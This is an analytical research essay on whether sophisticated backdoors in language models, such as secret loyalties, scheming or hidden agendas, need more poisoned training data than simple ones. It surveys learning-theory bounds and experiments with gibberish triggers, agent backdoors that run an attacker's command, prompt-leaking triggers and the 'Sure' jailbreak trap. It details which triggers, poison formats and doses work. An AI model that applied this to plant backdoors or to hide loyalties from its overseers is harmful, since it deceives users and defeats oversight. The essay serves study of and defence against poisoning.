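This is a good reply, but it is about whether behaviours keep their order, not whether the ones that people independently consider sophisticated need more poison. To test that, researchers need to measure sophistication before poisoning anything. They could then rank a set of behaviours, publish the ranking and see whether the amounts of poison follow it. Draganov and colleagues seem to accept the need for such a measure, since they list it as a separate piece of work.

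### Is sophistication a property of the poison or of the model?

One reader objected that no amount of poison can make a model scheme if it is incapable of scheming. More broadly, the reader argued that "sophistication" confuses how clever the attack is with how capable the model is, and that the model's capabilities limit which behaviours an attack can plant.

Similarly, Banerjee and Aarne think the main difference between a basic backdoor and a secret loyalty on their ladder is the model's capability, and that the method of attack may be identical. The same poison that gives today's model a simple bias might give a more capable one a disposition to scheme. If so, attackers could get more sophisticated behaviour over time without changing the poison.

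Sophistication can be defined relative to a model, just as the difficulty of a jump depends on the athlete. If a model can't do something at all, the difficulty for that model is infinite. This definition answers the objection to the word "sophistication", but it also means that no single table of how sophisticated different attacks are can apply to all models, because the values would change with each generation.

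A second response is that being able to do something is different from being disposed to do it. This distinction is clearest in an argument in the comments on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. The post claims that a loyalty probably needs much more data than a simple backdoor, because the model must learn to represent a principal, understand what would advance the principal's interests in different contexts, and apply this in new situations. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a current model told in its prompt that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party already has the knowledge of who the party are, what they want and how a secret supporter would act, so training wouldn't have to supply it.

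The post's author conceded that the wording had been imprecise but defended the conclusion. On this view, the difficulty lies in the model's goals rather than in knowledge. The attacker has to use training data alone to make the model pursue the principal's interests in situations unlike those in the data. A model might learn to give forbidden advice to users who say they want to help the party, yet do nothing unusual when writing code for an American drone programme.

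The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that pretraining data is full of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who hide their aims, so the model should already have a general pattern for this, and a fairly small amount of data might be enough to attach it to a cue. The commenter had also cited an experiment by Owain Evans's team, who fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details so that it answered as Adolf Hitler only when a formatting cue was present. The post's author replied that imitating a known figure is quite different from reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf. Neither side cited a test of that kind of loyalty, and the commenter suspected that training such a model would be the best way to settle the question. Still, for a capable model and a well-known principal, the amount of poison needed depends on how much it takes to change a disposition,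 and how complex the model's later plans might be could matter very little.

### Description length

One independent measure is the amount of information someone would have to add to a model to get the behaviour. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define this for ordinary tasks. For a task *T*, a required score *δ* and a model with parameters *θ*, the complexity is

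*C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* with access to *θ* ≥ *δ* }

where *P* is a computer program and its length is in bits. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra parameters. It can use everything in the model free of charge, so a behaviour that the model almost has already will have a short program.

The researchers measured this for school maths problems, translation and instruction following. Without help, the base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version needed about 5 million bits to reach the best score they could find for maths, and about 25 million for instruction following. Intuitive rankings of sophistication deserve some suspicion, because many people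 would have guessed that maths was the more sophisticated of the two.

The objection about capability also doesn't apply to this measure, because it is always relative to a model. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores, though this may be partly because the post-training data included examples of both tasks. The same behaviour can therefore be complex for a base model and simple for the finished assistant, so a researcher would have to say which one the attacker is poisoning.

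Description length can rank a secret loyalty as simpler than reciting a random string. Suppose a backdoor makes a model recite a particular string of 1,000 characters, each drawn at random from a set of 64. Each character takes 6 bits, so the string takes 6,000. The commenter's 40-word prompt for a secret loyalty takes about 2,000 bits as plain text, or fewer if the model compresses it. The secret loyalty is therefore the simpler behaviour if that prompt works as well as the commenter expects. Description length measures the information a model can't infer from what it has already learned, which has little to do with how dangerous the behaviour is. It may still predict how much poison an attack needs, but only experiments can show whether it does.

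To apply it to a backdoor, researchers would need a score that rewards the payload when the trigger is present and normal behaviour when it isn't, and they would have to calculate the two parts separately. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single average would fail. If a rule applies to a fraction *π* of inputs and saves *Δ* bits on each, learning it improves the average by *πΔ*. If a trigger occurred in one input in a million and its payload saved 100 bits, learning the backdoor would improve the average by only 0.0001 bits.

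More fundamentally, no procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues can report only the shortest one they found, which gives an upper limit on the minimum length. A comparison of two behaviours may therefore reflect how hard people searched, as it can with poison sets.

Researchers can also get an estimate from training logs. Donoway and colleagues add up how badly the model predicts each training example just before learning from it, compared with how well the finished model predicts new examples:

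EDL = Σ (*ℓᵢ* − *L*)

Here *ℓᵢ* is the number of bits the model needs to encode the answer in example *i* before it trains on that example, and *L* is the average number the finished model needs for a new one. Suppose a model trains on 100 examples, *ℓ* falls steadily from 10 bits to 2, and *L* is 2. On average *ℓ* exceeds *L* by 4 bits, so the model has absorbed about 400 bits that help it with new cases. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this kind of estimate by proving that a closely related quantity, prequential regret, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. The estimate depends on the training method, so two behaviours are comparable only if researchers train both in the same way.

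### The number of open demonstrations

Researchers could instead teach the behaviour openly. They would fine-tune an unpoisoned model on honest demonstrations, without trying to get past a filter or mixing in unrelated data, and find how many it needs to behave as intended in, say, 80% of new situations. The result is a number of examples, like a poison count, and the experiment takes fairly little compute for simple behaviours.

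The number of demonstrations needed would depend on whether training selects something the model already has or teaches it something new. Donoway and colleagues illustrate both cases with toy models. In one, the learner already has a list of possible rules and only needs to find out which applies. If there are 1,024 rules and a single example rules out all but one of them, that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty and the learner needs no more examples.

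In the other case, the learner has to see every one of *n* separate concepts before it can generalise. If the examples come at random, the expected number it needs is

*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

That is about 29 examples for 10 concepts and 519 for 100. The post's author and the commenter disagree about secret loyalties largely along these lines. The attacker needs hundreds of demonstrations if a model has to learn separately what loyalty means in coding, policy advice and a hundred other settings, but a handful might be enough if the model already has a general idea of a secret supporter and the demonstrations only have to select it.

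If the poisoned data contains only conversations about policy, researchers should therefore also test the model on coding tasks and decisions about training its successor. Otherwise, the count of poisoned examples will describe a much narrower behaviour than the one the attacker wants. The researchers would also need to fix the target score in advance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few examples often gives a large improvement without reaching the best possible performance, so the same behaviour could look easy to plant with a target of 60% and hard with a target of 95%.

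This measure is the most likely of the three to predict how much poison an attack needs, but partly because it is so similar to poisoning. If the attack also happens in fine-tuning, an open demonstration and a poisoned example may be nearly the same document, so it would be unsurprising if the two counts matched. A fairer test would use the number of demonstrations needed in fine-tuning to predict how many documents an attacker needs in pretraining, where the poison is scattered through a huge corpus and the model hasn't yet been trained as an assistant.

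### How often an unpoisoned model does it when prompted

The easiest measure to obtain requires no training. Researchers would ask an unpoisoned model many times to show the behaviour and record how often it succeeds. They could convert a success rate *r* into bits as −log₂ *r*, so a rate of 50% is 1 bit and a rate of one in a thousand is about 10 bits. The instructions, number of attempts and scoring would have to be comparable across behaviours, because a better prompt can easily change the rate.

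If a model passes the test by carrying out a hidden plan when told to, a lack of capability doesn't protect it from an attacker. A failure is harder to interpret because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a capability the model has but doesn't show can look exactly like one it lacks. The model may be refusing, or the prompt may be bad. Testing a version without safety training would rule out refusal. Fine-tuning on a few examples would help with a bad prompt, but it would also turn this measure into the previous one.

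A prompt supplies the goal every time, whereas poisoning has to store it in the model's parameters, so a high rate under prompting doesn't show that the behaviour would be easy to plant. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a way to compare the two by counting how many bits a text saves when the model reads it in a prompt and how many it saves when the model trains on it. It also cites an earlier comparison that found models drew several kinds of inference more flexibly from examples in a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same examples. If that holds for dispositions too, prompted rates will make open-ended behaviours such as secret loyalties look easier to plant than they are.

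## What learning theory says about the minimum

A failed poisoning experiment rules out only the method the researchers tried, but a proof can rule out every method at once. Learning theorists have proved several such limits, mostly for small classifiers rather than language models. Most of these limits are stated as a share of the training data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. The two kinds of result are largely compatible because each theorem covers only certain inputs.

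### Limits on the share of bad data

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much bad data a learner can survive. The learner tries to work out a rule from labelled examples. Each example is honest with probability 1 − β, and otherwise comes from an adversary who knows everything about the learner. For almost any kind of rule, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε unless

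β < ε/(1 + ε).

To guarantee an error below 10%, the share of bad examples must be below about 9.1%, and extra data or computing power doesn't help.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. In the first, 10% of the genuine positive examples are of type U, and the adversary inserts examples of type W, which are really negative. In the second, the two types swap roles. When the adversary controls 1/11 of the examples, the genuine examples of U or W make up 10% of the remaining 10/11, which is also 1/11, so the learner sees U and W equally often in both situations and can only guess which type is genuine. The limit still stands, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) extends it to several other kinds of adversary.

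The error in this theorem is an average over ordinary inputs. Kearns and Li note that a learner can more or less ignore extremely unlikely examples because they add negligible error, and an input containing a rare trigger is an extreme case. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the data. At that share, the theorem only rules out guaranteeing an error below about 0.00016%. A model could easily keep its average error under 1% and still print gibberish every time the trigger appeared.

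Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture a limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate for a given input. If the most efficient possible learner needs *n* clean examples to get that input right, the limit for a training set of *N* examples is about *N*/*n*, up to a constant factor. If *n* is 1,000 and *N* is a million, the limit is around 1,000. Their attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them.

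They prove the conjecture for three simple kinds of task, one of which helps to explain the apparent conflict. In that task, a learner has to memorise arbitrary labels for, say, 10,000 unrelated inputs. With a million training examples, it sees each input about 100 times, so an attacker needs to tamper with about 100 examples to corrupt one label. With ten million examples, the attacker needs about 1,000. The attacker needs more poison only because the larger training set contains more clean examples of that input. If an input never appears in the clean data, the attacker has no clean examples to outweigh, however large the training set is.

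Because a language model does more than memorise, it might learn from millions of ordinary documents that odd strings rarely matter, and a good defence could use this to resist more poison as the corpus grows. The conjecture would still be consistent with attacks that need only a constant number of poisoned examples, because it limits what the best defence can tolerate, and ordinary training may tolerate much less. One defence that approaches the limit splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. If 1,000 models would all vote correctly without poison, an attacker has to corrupt about 500 of them, and each poisoned example affects only one model. With twice as much data, the developer could train 2,000 models on parts of the same size and the attacker would need about twice as much poison, but training one model on all the data doesn't provide this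 protection.

### The cost of reaching a chosen model

An attacker may have a specific model in mind, perhaps one that gets certain questions wrong. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, prove a lower limit on the number of examples the attacker must add to produce it. Their setting is models with a convex loss, for which training can reliably find the best fit. Loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits the data, and training picks the model with the lowest total. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the number of poisoned examples must be at least

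(target's loss on clean data − rival's loss on clean data) / (largest advantage one example can give the target)

for every rival model. If the target's loss on the clean data is 500 units higher than a rival's, and no example can favour the target by more than 2 units, the attacker needs at least 250 examples.

Suya and colleagues calculated this limit for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, trained on 13,007 images. For target models with error rates of about 5%, 10% and 15%, the attacker needs at least 874, 3,850 and 4,904 poisoned images. Their own attack used 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192, so the true minimum for each target lies between the two figures. Even the smallest limit equals about 7% of the training set, a large share for modest damage.

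Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, express a similar limit as a ratio. At a model where training has settled, the pushes from all the examples cancel out. For the attacker's target to be such a model, the poison must cancel the push from the clean data:

*g*(clean) + *r* × *g*(poison) = 0

where *g* is the average gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the push, and *r* is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. In logistic regression, a standard way to fit a two-way classifier, one example can resist the clean data only up to a fixed amount. The attacker therefore needs *r* to be at least about 3.6 times the inner product of the target's parameters with the clean gradient. If that product is 0.1, *r* must be at least 0.36, or 3,600 poisoned examples for 10,000 clean ones and 36,000 for 100,000.

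Some targets have no such threshold. If the inner product is negative, the clean data already pushes in a direction that helps the attacker, and any share of poison can be enough. Any share can also be enough for every target in least-squares regression, because a sufficiently extreme example can push as hard as the attacker likes.

Lu and colleagues calculated thresholds for five image classifiers, using targets that cut accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points. The thresholds ranged from 0.98 to 2.48, meaning the attacker would need roughly as much poison as clean data, or more. These figures use the formula for two classes, which the researchers found more predictive than the one they proved for tasks with many classes. The many-class formula gives thresholds about four times lower, and about eleven times lower for one dataset. An attacker who settles for less than the full target needs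 far less poison. Adding 3% poison cut one classifier's accuracy by about 23 points, a third of the damage its target would have done.

In both papers, the minimum amount of poisoned data is higher when the target model conflicts with the clean data, whether or not the model is sophisticated. A model that confuses 1s and 7s is crude, but it conflicts with thousands of clean images. A backdoored model might carry out an elaborate plan when it sees the trigger and still match an ordinary model on every clean example. Its extra loss on clean data would then be zero, and both papers' lower bounds on the poisoned data would be roughly zero, apart from any penalty on large weights. The backdoor might still be hard to plant, but these theorems don't prove that it would be.

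### Spare capacity and backdoors

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study backdoors directly. They define a learning problem's memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. For example, a spam filter might assign a weight to a word that no ordinary email contains. An attacker can use that weight for a backdoor without changing how the filter treats ordinary emails.

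A backdoor that meets the theory's definition of success exists if the capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and is impossible if the capacity is zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a later account of the same theory, adds that a capacity of *k* lets an attacker plant *k* backdoors at once. Large language models presumably have plenty of capacity for rare strings, though nobody has calculated it for such a model.

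For classifiers with unused features of this kind, Manoj and Blum also prove that a backdoor succeeds once the number of poisoned examples reaches about

(1/ε) × (VC + log(1/δ))

where ε is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the learner is. A linear classifier with 1,000 features has a VC dimension of 1,001. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 10,000 examples, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

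The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in this formula. Manoj and Blum point out that the poison can therefore be a vanishingly small share of the data, provided there are enough poisoned examples. They published this four years before the 250-document experiment, and it is the closest any of these theorems comes to predicting a constant count. But the formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, and the true minimum could be much smaller. The formula also depends on how flexible the learner is, not on how complex the payload is, and the payload is always a single wrong label.

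Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor linear models and some simple neural networks, even if the attacker hasn't seen the clean data. However, at least in the proof for linear classifiers, the numbers in that example must grow roughly in proportion to the size of the training set, so the amount of poison still grows by most other measures. In their experiments, examples with much smaller numbers than the proof requires were enough. It is hard to say what this means for text, since a document consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and an attacker can't make a token ten times larger.

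### A Bayesian illustration

A simple calculation shows how a constant count and a constant share can both arise. It describes an idealised learner that weighs evidence perfectly, and all the numbers are invented. The learner considers two hypotheses. Under the first, text containing the trigger is like any other text. Under the second, the model should behave differently on the trigger. Bayes' rule gives

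log₂(final odds) = log₂(prior odds) + Σ log₂[*P*(document | second) / *P*(document | first)]

where the odds are those in favour of the second hypothesis, and the sum runs over all the training documents. Each term is that document's evidence, in bits. A document that is 1,024 times as probable under the second hypothesis provides 10 bits.

Suppose the prior odds against the second hypothesis are *K* bits, and each poisoned document provides *e* bits of evidence for it. The learner switches to the second hypothesis once the number of poisoned documents exceeds *K*/*e*. If *K* is 1,000, the attacker needs 100 documents to reach even odds when each provides 10 bits, and 1,000 documents when each provides 1 bit.

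A clean document without the trigger is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm adds 0 to the sum. Adding a billion such documents therefore doesn't change how many poisoned ones it takes to make the learner switch.

The result changes if some clean documents contain the trigger and behave normally. If there are *m* of these, each with *d* bits of evidence against the planted behaviour, the attacker needs

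(*K* + *md*)/*e*

documents. In the table, one clean document in a million contains the trigger, *d* is 5, and *K* and *e* are 1,000 and 10.

| Clean documents | Clean documents with the trigger | Poisoned documents needed | The same as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 105 | 0.00105% |
| 100 million | 100 | 150 | 0.00015% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 600 | 0.00006% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 5,100 | 0.00005% |

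As the corpus grows, the required count of poisoned examples hardly changes at first, while their share falls quickly. Later the share levels off and the count grows in proportion to the corpus. Someone who tested only the first two rows would find a nearly constant count and could easily expect that pattern to continue indefinitely. It would continue for a truly unique trigger, because *m* stays at zero. For a broad behaviour, the second term dominates almost from the start. The toy model in which clean data counteracts the poison makes the same distinction, but this calculation also includes a minimum amount of evidence.

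### What the calculation implies for complex objectives

A learner that prefers simple rules might halve a rule's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. *K* would then be roughly the description length of the planted behaviour, so a more complex behaviour would need more evidence, but only in proportion to its complexity. If each document still provided 10 bits of evidence, a behaviour ten times as complex would need 1,000 documents instead of 100. Expecting a hidden agenda to need millions of times as much poison as gibberish would require a further reason.

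One possible reason is that each document provides less evidence. A document of random tokens after a trigger is very improbable under the ordinary hypothesis, whereas an honest author is almost as likely as an attacker to write a plausible conversation that slightly favours one government. If each such conversation provided 0.01 bits of evidence, even the 1,000-bit behaviour would need 100,000 documents. An attacker who makes poison look more natural to get past a filter may also be reducing *e*, but only if the filter looks for the same features that provide evidence for the behaviour.

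A more serious obstacle is that the poisoned data may also support a simpler behaviour. Suppose an attacker wants a model that serves a company in every way it can, which takes 1,000 bits to describe. The poisoned documents show the model praising the company's products. They fit a simple habit of praising the products as well as they fit the intended loyalty, and the habit takes only 200 bits to describe. More documents of this kind would not close the 800-bit gap, however many the attacker adds, because each supports both behaviours equally. The attacker would need documents that distinguish the two, such as examples of the model helping the company in unrelated work. If one poisoned document in 100 did this and provided 10 bits of evidence for the intended loyalty, closing the gap would take 80 such documents, or 8,000 poisoned documents in total.

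The variety of the poison may therefore matter more than the amount for sophisticated objectives. The same problem arises when an attacker wants a model to misbehave only when nobody is watching, because the poisoned documents have to favor that condition over all the simpler ones that would otherwise fit them.

Behaviours that cover many kinds of input could also need separate poison for each kind. The Lethal Dose Conjecture gives a dose for a single input, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) warns against assuming that the poison needed to corrupt one input will corrupt many, because different inputs may need different poison. As with open demonstrations, the total then depends on how far the model generalises from one kind of input to the rest.

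### Where gradient descent departs from the calculation

Real language models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters in many small steps, and they seem to use evidence much less efficiently than the ideal learner. Each poisoned document in the gibberish experiment contained at least 400 random tokens. If a model that expected gibberish predicted each of these tokens just 1 bit better than an ordinary model, 100 documents would provide at least 40,000 bits of evidence. That should be far more than enough for a rule as simple as printing random tokens after a certain string, yet attacks with 100 documents failed in every model. For the calculation to fit the experiment, the ratio *K*/*e* would have to be between 100 and 250, which is hard to explain with realistic values for an ideal learner.

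Researchers could check this by halving the random text in each document. If models add up evidence, the attack should need about twice as many documents. If models mainly need a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues suspect, the number of documents should hardly change.

The sum in Bayes' rule doesn't depend on document order and has no learning rate, but both had large effects on how well the poison worked in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. The claim that neutral clean documents add nothing also fails in practice. Further clean pretraining weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, while Clarke and colleagues found that clean data could make a backdoor much stronger.

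The prior odds may not stay fixed either. Developers often discourage large weights by adding a penalty to the average loss per example. If the penalty's strength stays the same as the dataset grows, its size relative to the total loss grows in proportion to the number of examples. The full limit by Suya and colleagues includes a term of this kind. In the Bayesian calculation, *K* might then be 1,000 bits for a corpus of 100 million documents and 10,000 bits for a billion, so even an attack with a unique trigger would need to poison a constant share of the corpus. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed flat in the gibberish experiment, which suggests that pretraining doesn't work this way over the range tested, perhaps because it stops long before the model reaches the best balance between loss and penalty.

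What an attack needs can also depend on how the model learns, even when the data is the same. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) compare a linear classifier with one that also has a single feature tuned to the trigger, which represents how neural networks develop useful features during training. When a share π of one class is poisoned, the trigger strength required is proportional to π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier and π^(−1/4) for the one with the tuned feature. Cutting the poison to a hundredth therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong for the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong with the tuned feature. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, with 1% poison and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the tuned feature and 15% without it.

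They overstate this result by presenting it as an explanation for the constant count. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows 22-fold, their formula requires a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen their trigger. The poisoned share matters in this theory because the clean data varies in the direction of the trigger, so some ordinary examples look slightly triggered. As that variation shrinks towards zero, so does the required strength, whatever the share. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, so it can't give a minimum number of examples. Its payload, like Manoj and Blum's, is one wrong label, so it doesn't show how the minimum would change if the model had to learn something more complicated.

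## Measured amounts for different planted behaviours

Most of these theorems cover payloads no more complicated than a wrong label, so only experiments can show whether a harder behaviour needs more poisoned data. The most useful experiments plant several behaviours in one study, because the model, clean data and training method can then stay the same, but even these studies usually change something else along with the behaviour.

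### The same dose for different payloads

Zhang's group released its study in October 2024, a year before the 250-document result. The group trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens, were poison. Each model got poison for one of four objectives. Three were behaviours set off by a trigger: printing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which could expose confidential instructions) and complying with harmful requests. The fourth objective had no trigger, and used poison that favoured one product over a rival, or the wrong answer to a factual comparison. The group then gave every model supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

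The gibberish backdoor survived post-training best. The poisoned models printed gibberish for up to 100% of the prompts that contained the trigger, and wrote as well as unpoisoned models when it was absent. In the smallest model, the trigger for the prompt-repeating backdoor did slightly worse than a handwritten request that makes unpoisoned models reveal their prompts, but it did better in larger models. The planted preferences also survived, and carried over to questions that weren't in the poisoned data. But models poisoned to comply with harmful requests were not consistently less safe than unpoisoned models.

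It is difficult to tell from this failure whether a harder behaviour needs more poison. The group says ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor, yet the trigger still had a drastic effect, often making the models produce incoherent text. A sample the group printed from the 7-billion-parameter model before post-training was also muddled, whereas the samples of repeated prompts and biased comparisons from that stage were almost perfect. The models may therefore never have learned to answer harmful requests properly. The group suggests they weren't capable enough, since they had trained on only 5% of the data that models of this design normally get. If so, more poison alone might not have helped much.

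Each preference also got less poison than the 0.1% figure suggests. The group seems to have taught each model 100 comparisons at once, so if it divided the poison evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. That share was enough for gibberish when the group reduced the amount of poison. Each preference may therefore have needed no more poison than a gibberish backdoor, even though it had no trigger.

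*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) seemed to find large differences between payloads. It fine-tuned three kinds of agent, each with its own backdoor. The agent that operates a computer had to download and run a file, the shopping agent had to buy a particular product, and the browsing agent had to click a hidden button. When poison made up 20% of the fine-tuning data for a 6-billion-parameter model, these attacks succeeded 35.0%, 86.1% and 91.2% of the time, respectively. The file-download attack reached only 85.0% even when all the data was poisoned.

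Those figures come from AdaLoRA, a method that saves computing power by training only a small set of added parameters. With QLoRA, another method of this kind, all three attacks succeeded 100% of the time at the same 20% dose. The attacks might still differ under QLoRA at lower doses, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. The tasks also differed in where the trigger appeared, not just in the payload. The trigger was in the user's instructions for the computer-operating agent and on a web page for the other two.

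### The same command with two triggers

In their October 2026 study, Hu and colleagues kept the payload fixed and changed the trigger. They trained models of three sizes using Alibaba's Qwen3 design, then used clean post-training data to turn them into command-line agents. One trigger was a rare string hidden in the material around an unrelated task, such as a pasted chat message. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, an ordinary string that could appear in a user's own request.

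The table shows results after all post-training, with 0.1% poison written as prose that states the rule. Each figure is an average over three models, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts in which the payload appeared, so it estimates the attacker's chance of success on a single try.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Range | Pass@1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
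| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 0.0–1.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 1.5–25.7% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 37.2–61.8% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% | 0.0–1.1% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% | 0.2–4.0% |

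For the largest model, the ordinary string was about nine times as successful as the rare one by Pass@32, but about 28 times by Pass@1. The agent ran the attacker's command in half of all attempts with the ordinary string and in fewer than one in fifty with the rare one.

The successes with the rare string also clustered on certain prompts. In the best of the three 4-billion-parameter models, the payload appeared in 3.96% of attempts. If that chance were the same for every prompt, the proportion of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

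1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 73%.

The measured figure was 20.0%. The payload therefore appeared in about a fifth of attempts on the prompts where it appeared at all, and it never appeared in 32 tries on the other 80% of prompts.

The ordinary string worked better than the rare one, but some of the gap may come from differences in the requests. The prompts with the ordinary string asked the agent to set something up, and the payload, fetching and running a script, is a plausible response to such a request. For the rare string, the researchers removed tasks that involved downloading or installing, so the payload never suited what the user wanted. They also checked that poisoned models almost never ran the command on the rare-string tasks without the trigger (at most 0.06% of attempts), but they don't describe a similar check for set-up requests that mention some other path. Without one, it is hard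 to tell how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name.

The ordinary trigger was a pattern rather than one exact string. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.0% for paths that never appeared in the poisoned data and 92.2% for paths that did. The model had generalised from the examples, so a trigger that requires some generalisation isn't necessarily harder to plant than one the model can memorise.

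The form of the poison mattered even more than the trigger. Prose scored 92.7% by Pass@32 and 50.9% by Pass@1, while demonstrations scored 3.2% and 0.1%. With the rare string, demonstrations hardly ever worked at any size.

The three largest models with the ordinary string also differed widely before post-training. One ran the command for 85.0% of prompts, and the other two for about 4% and 1%. After post-training, all three ran it for close to 90% of prompts or more, so comparing the base models would have been badly misleading.

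All these runs planted the same fixed command. The attacker can change the script that the command fetches, so the consequences could be serious and varied, but the model has to learn only one short piece of text. The study shows how much the trigger, the model and the form of the poison can matter when the payload stays the same. It did not test a payload that the model had to work out for itself.

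### How far the dose could fall

Zhang's group tested smaller amounts of poison only for gibberish, its most potent attack. Poisoning 0.01% of the training data worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size, and 0.001%, or about a million tokens, still had a clear effect after post-training. The group also tried 0.0001%, or about 100,000 tokens, but doesn't claim that this was enough. The threshold therefore seems to lie between 100,000 and a million tokens. This fits fairly well with the experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 100 documents (168,000 tokens) failed and 250 documents (420,000 tokens) succeeded. However, Souly's models had no post-training, and the two groups used different poison.

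The exact command faded much sooner. Hu and colleagues compared three doses of the rare string in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, using one 4-billion-parameter model for each dose.

| Poison share | Documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The drop from the first row to the second is probably less steep than it looks, because the first row shows the most successful of the three models that the researchers trained at that dose. The average for the three was 10.5%. At the lowest dose, the payload appeared in about 22 of 32,000 attempts, spread over 14 of the 1,000 prompts. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real. But the attack worked less than once in a thousand attempts, so the dose would not be sufficient by almost any reasonable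 definition.

A second test, with the trigger in a different position, gave 22.4%, 0.4% and 1.7%. The lowest dose again gave a higher result than the middle one, so the odd order probably comes from noise in the single training runs rather than from the test.

In ten further runs, the researchers scaled each model's corpus to its size. The payload never appeared in the five runs with 250 poisoned documents. These documents are much shorter than the gibberish ones, so this result alone doesn't show that a command needs more poison than gibberish. But 2,500 of them contain slightly more tokens than 250 gibberish documents, and the results were close to zero in every model that got 2,500. That is better evidence that the command needs more, although these agents, unlike the gibberish models, had also been through post-training.

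With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the payload appeared for 0.6% of prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also produced the payload more often than all three models of that size in the main experiment, even though those had ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the poison share. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share can explain this. It might be luck, or the smaller corpus might have helped in some other way, but one run per setting isn't enough to tell.

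The threshold is even less certain for the more successful trigger, the ordinary string. The researchers tested it in the 4-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents, which failed, and with about 500,000, which worked very well. The number needed for 50% success could be almost anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

### A word, a sentence and a loyalty

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute for researchers to try many more doses of poisoned data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, November 2025) describes a backdoor whose poisoned examples were harmful questions with a trigger word, each answered with a single word of agreement and no harmful content. The researchers then tested whether the trained model agreed to new harmful requests, and whether it went on to fulfil them.

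Two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, learned to agree from remarkably few examples. The rate rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples went from 20 to 50, and it made little difference whether the whole training set held 1,000 examples or 10,000. The models also went on to give a harmful answer to 60% to 80% of the requests, about five times as often as without the trigger. (These are medians over three runs, each tested on 100 requests that the original model had refused.)

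With the same amount of poisoned data, a simple behaviour was more reliable than a more serious one and varied less from run to run. The harmful answers in the more serious case are far longer and differ for every request, but they needed no poisoned examples of their own because the models could already write them.

GPT-3.5-turbo learned the word of agreement at about the same dose, but it stopped there and produced almost no harmful answers, even with up to 400 poisoned examples. For this model, the threshold for agreement did not indicate how much poison the harmful behaviour would need, or whether this kind of poison could produce it at all.

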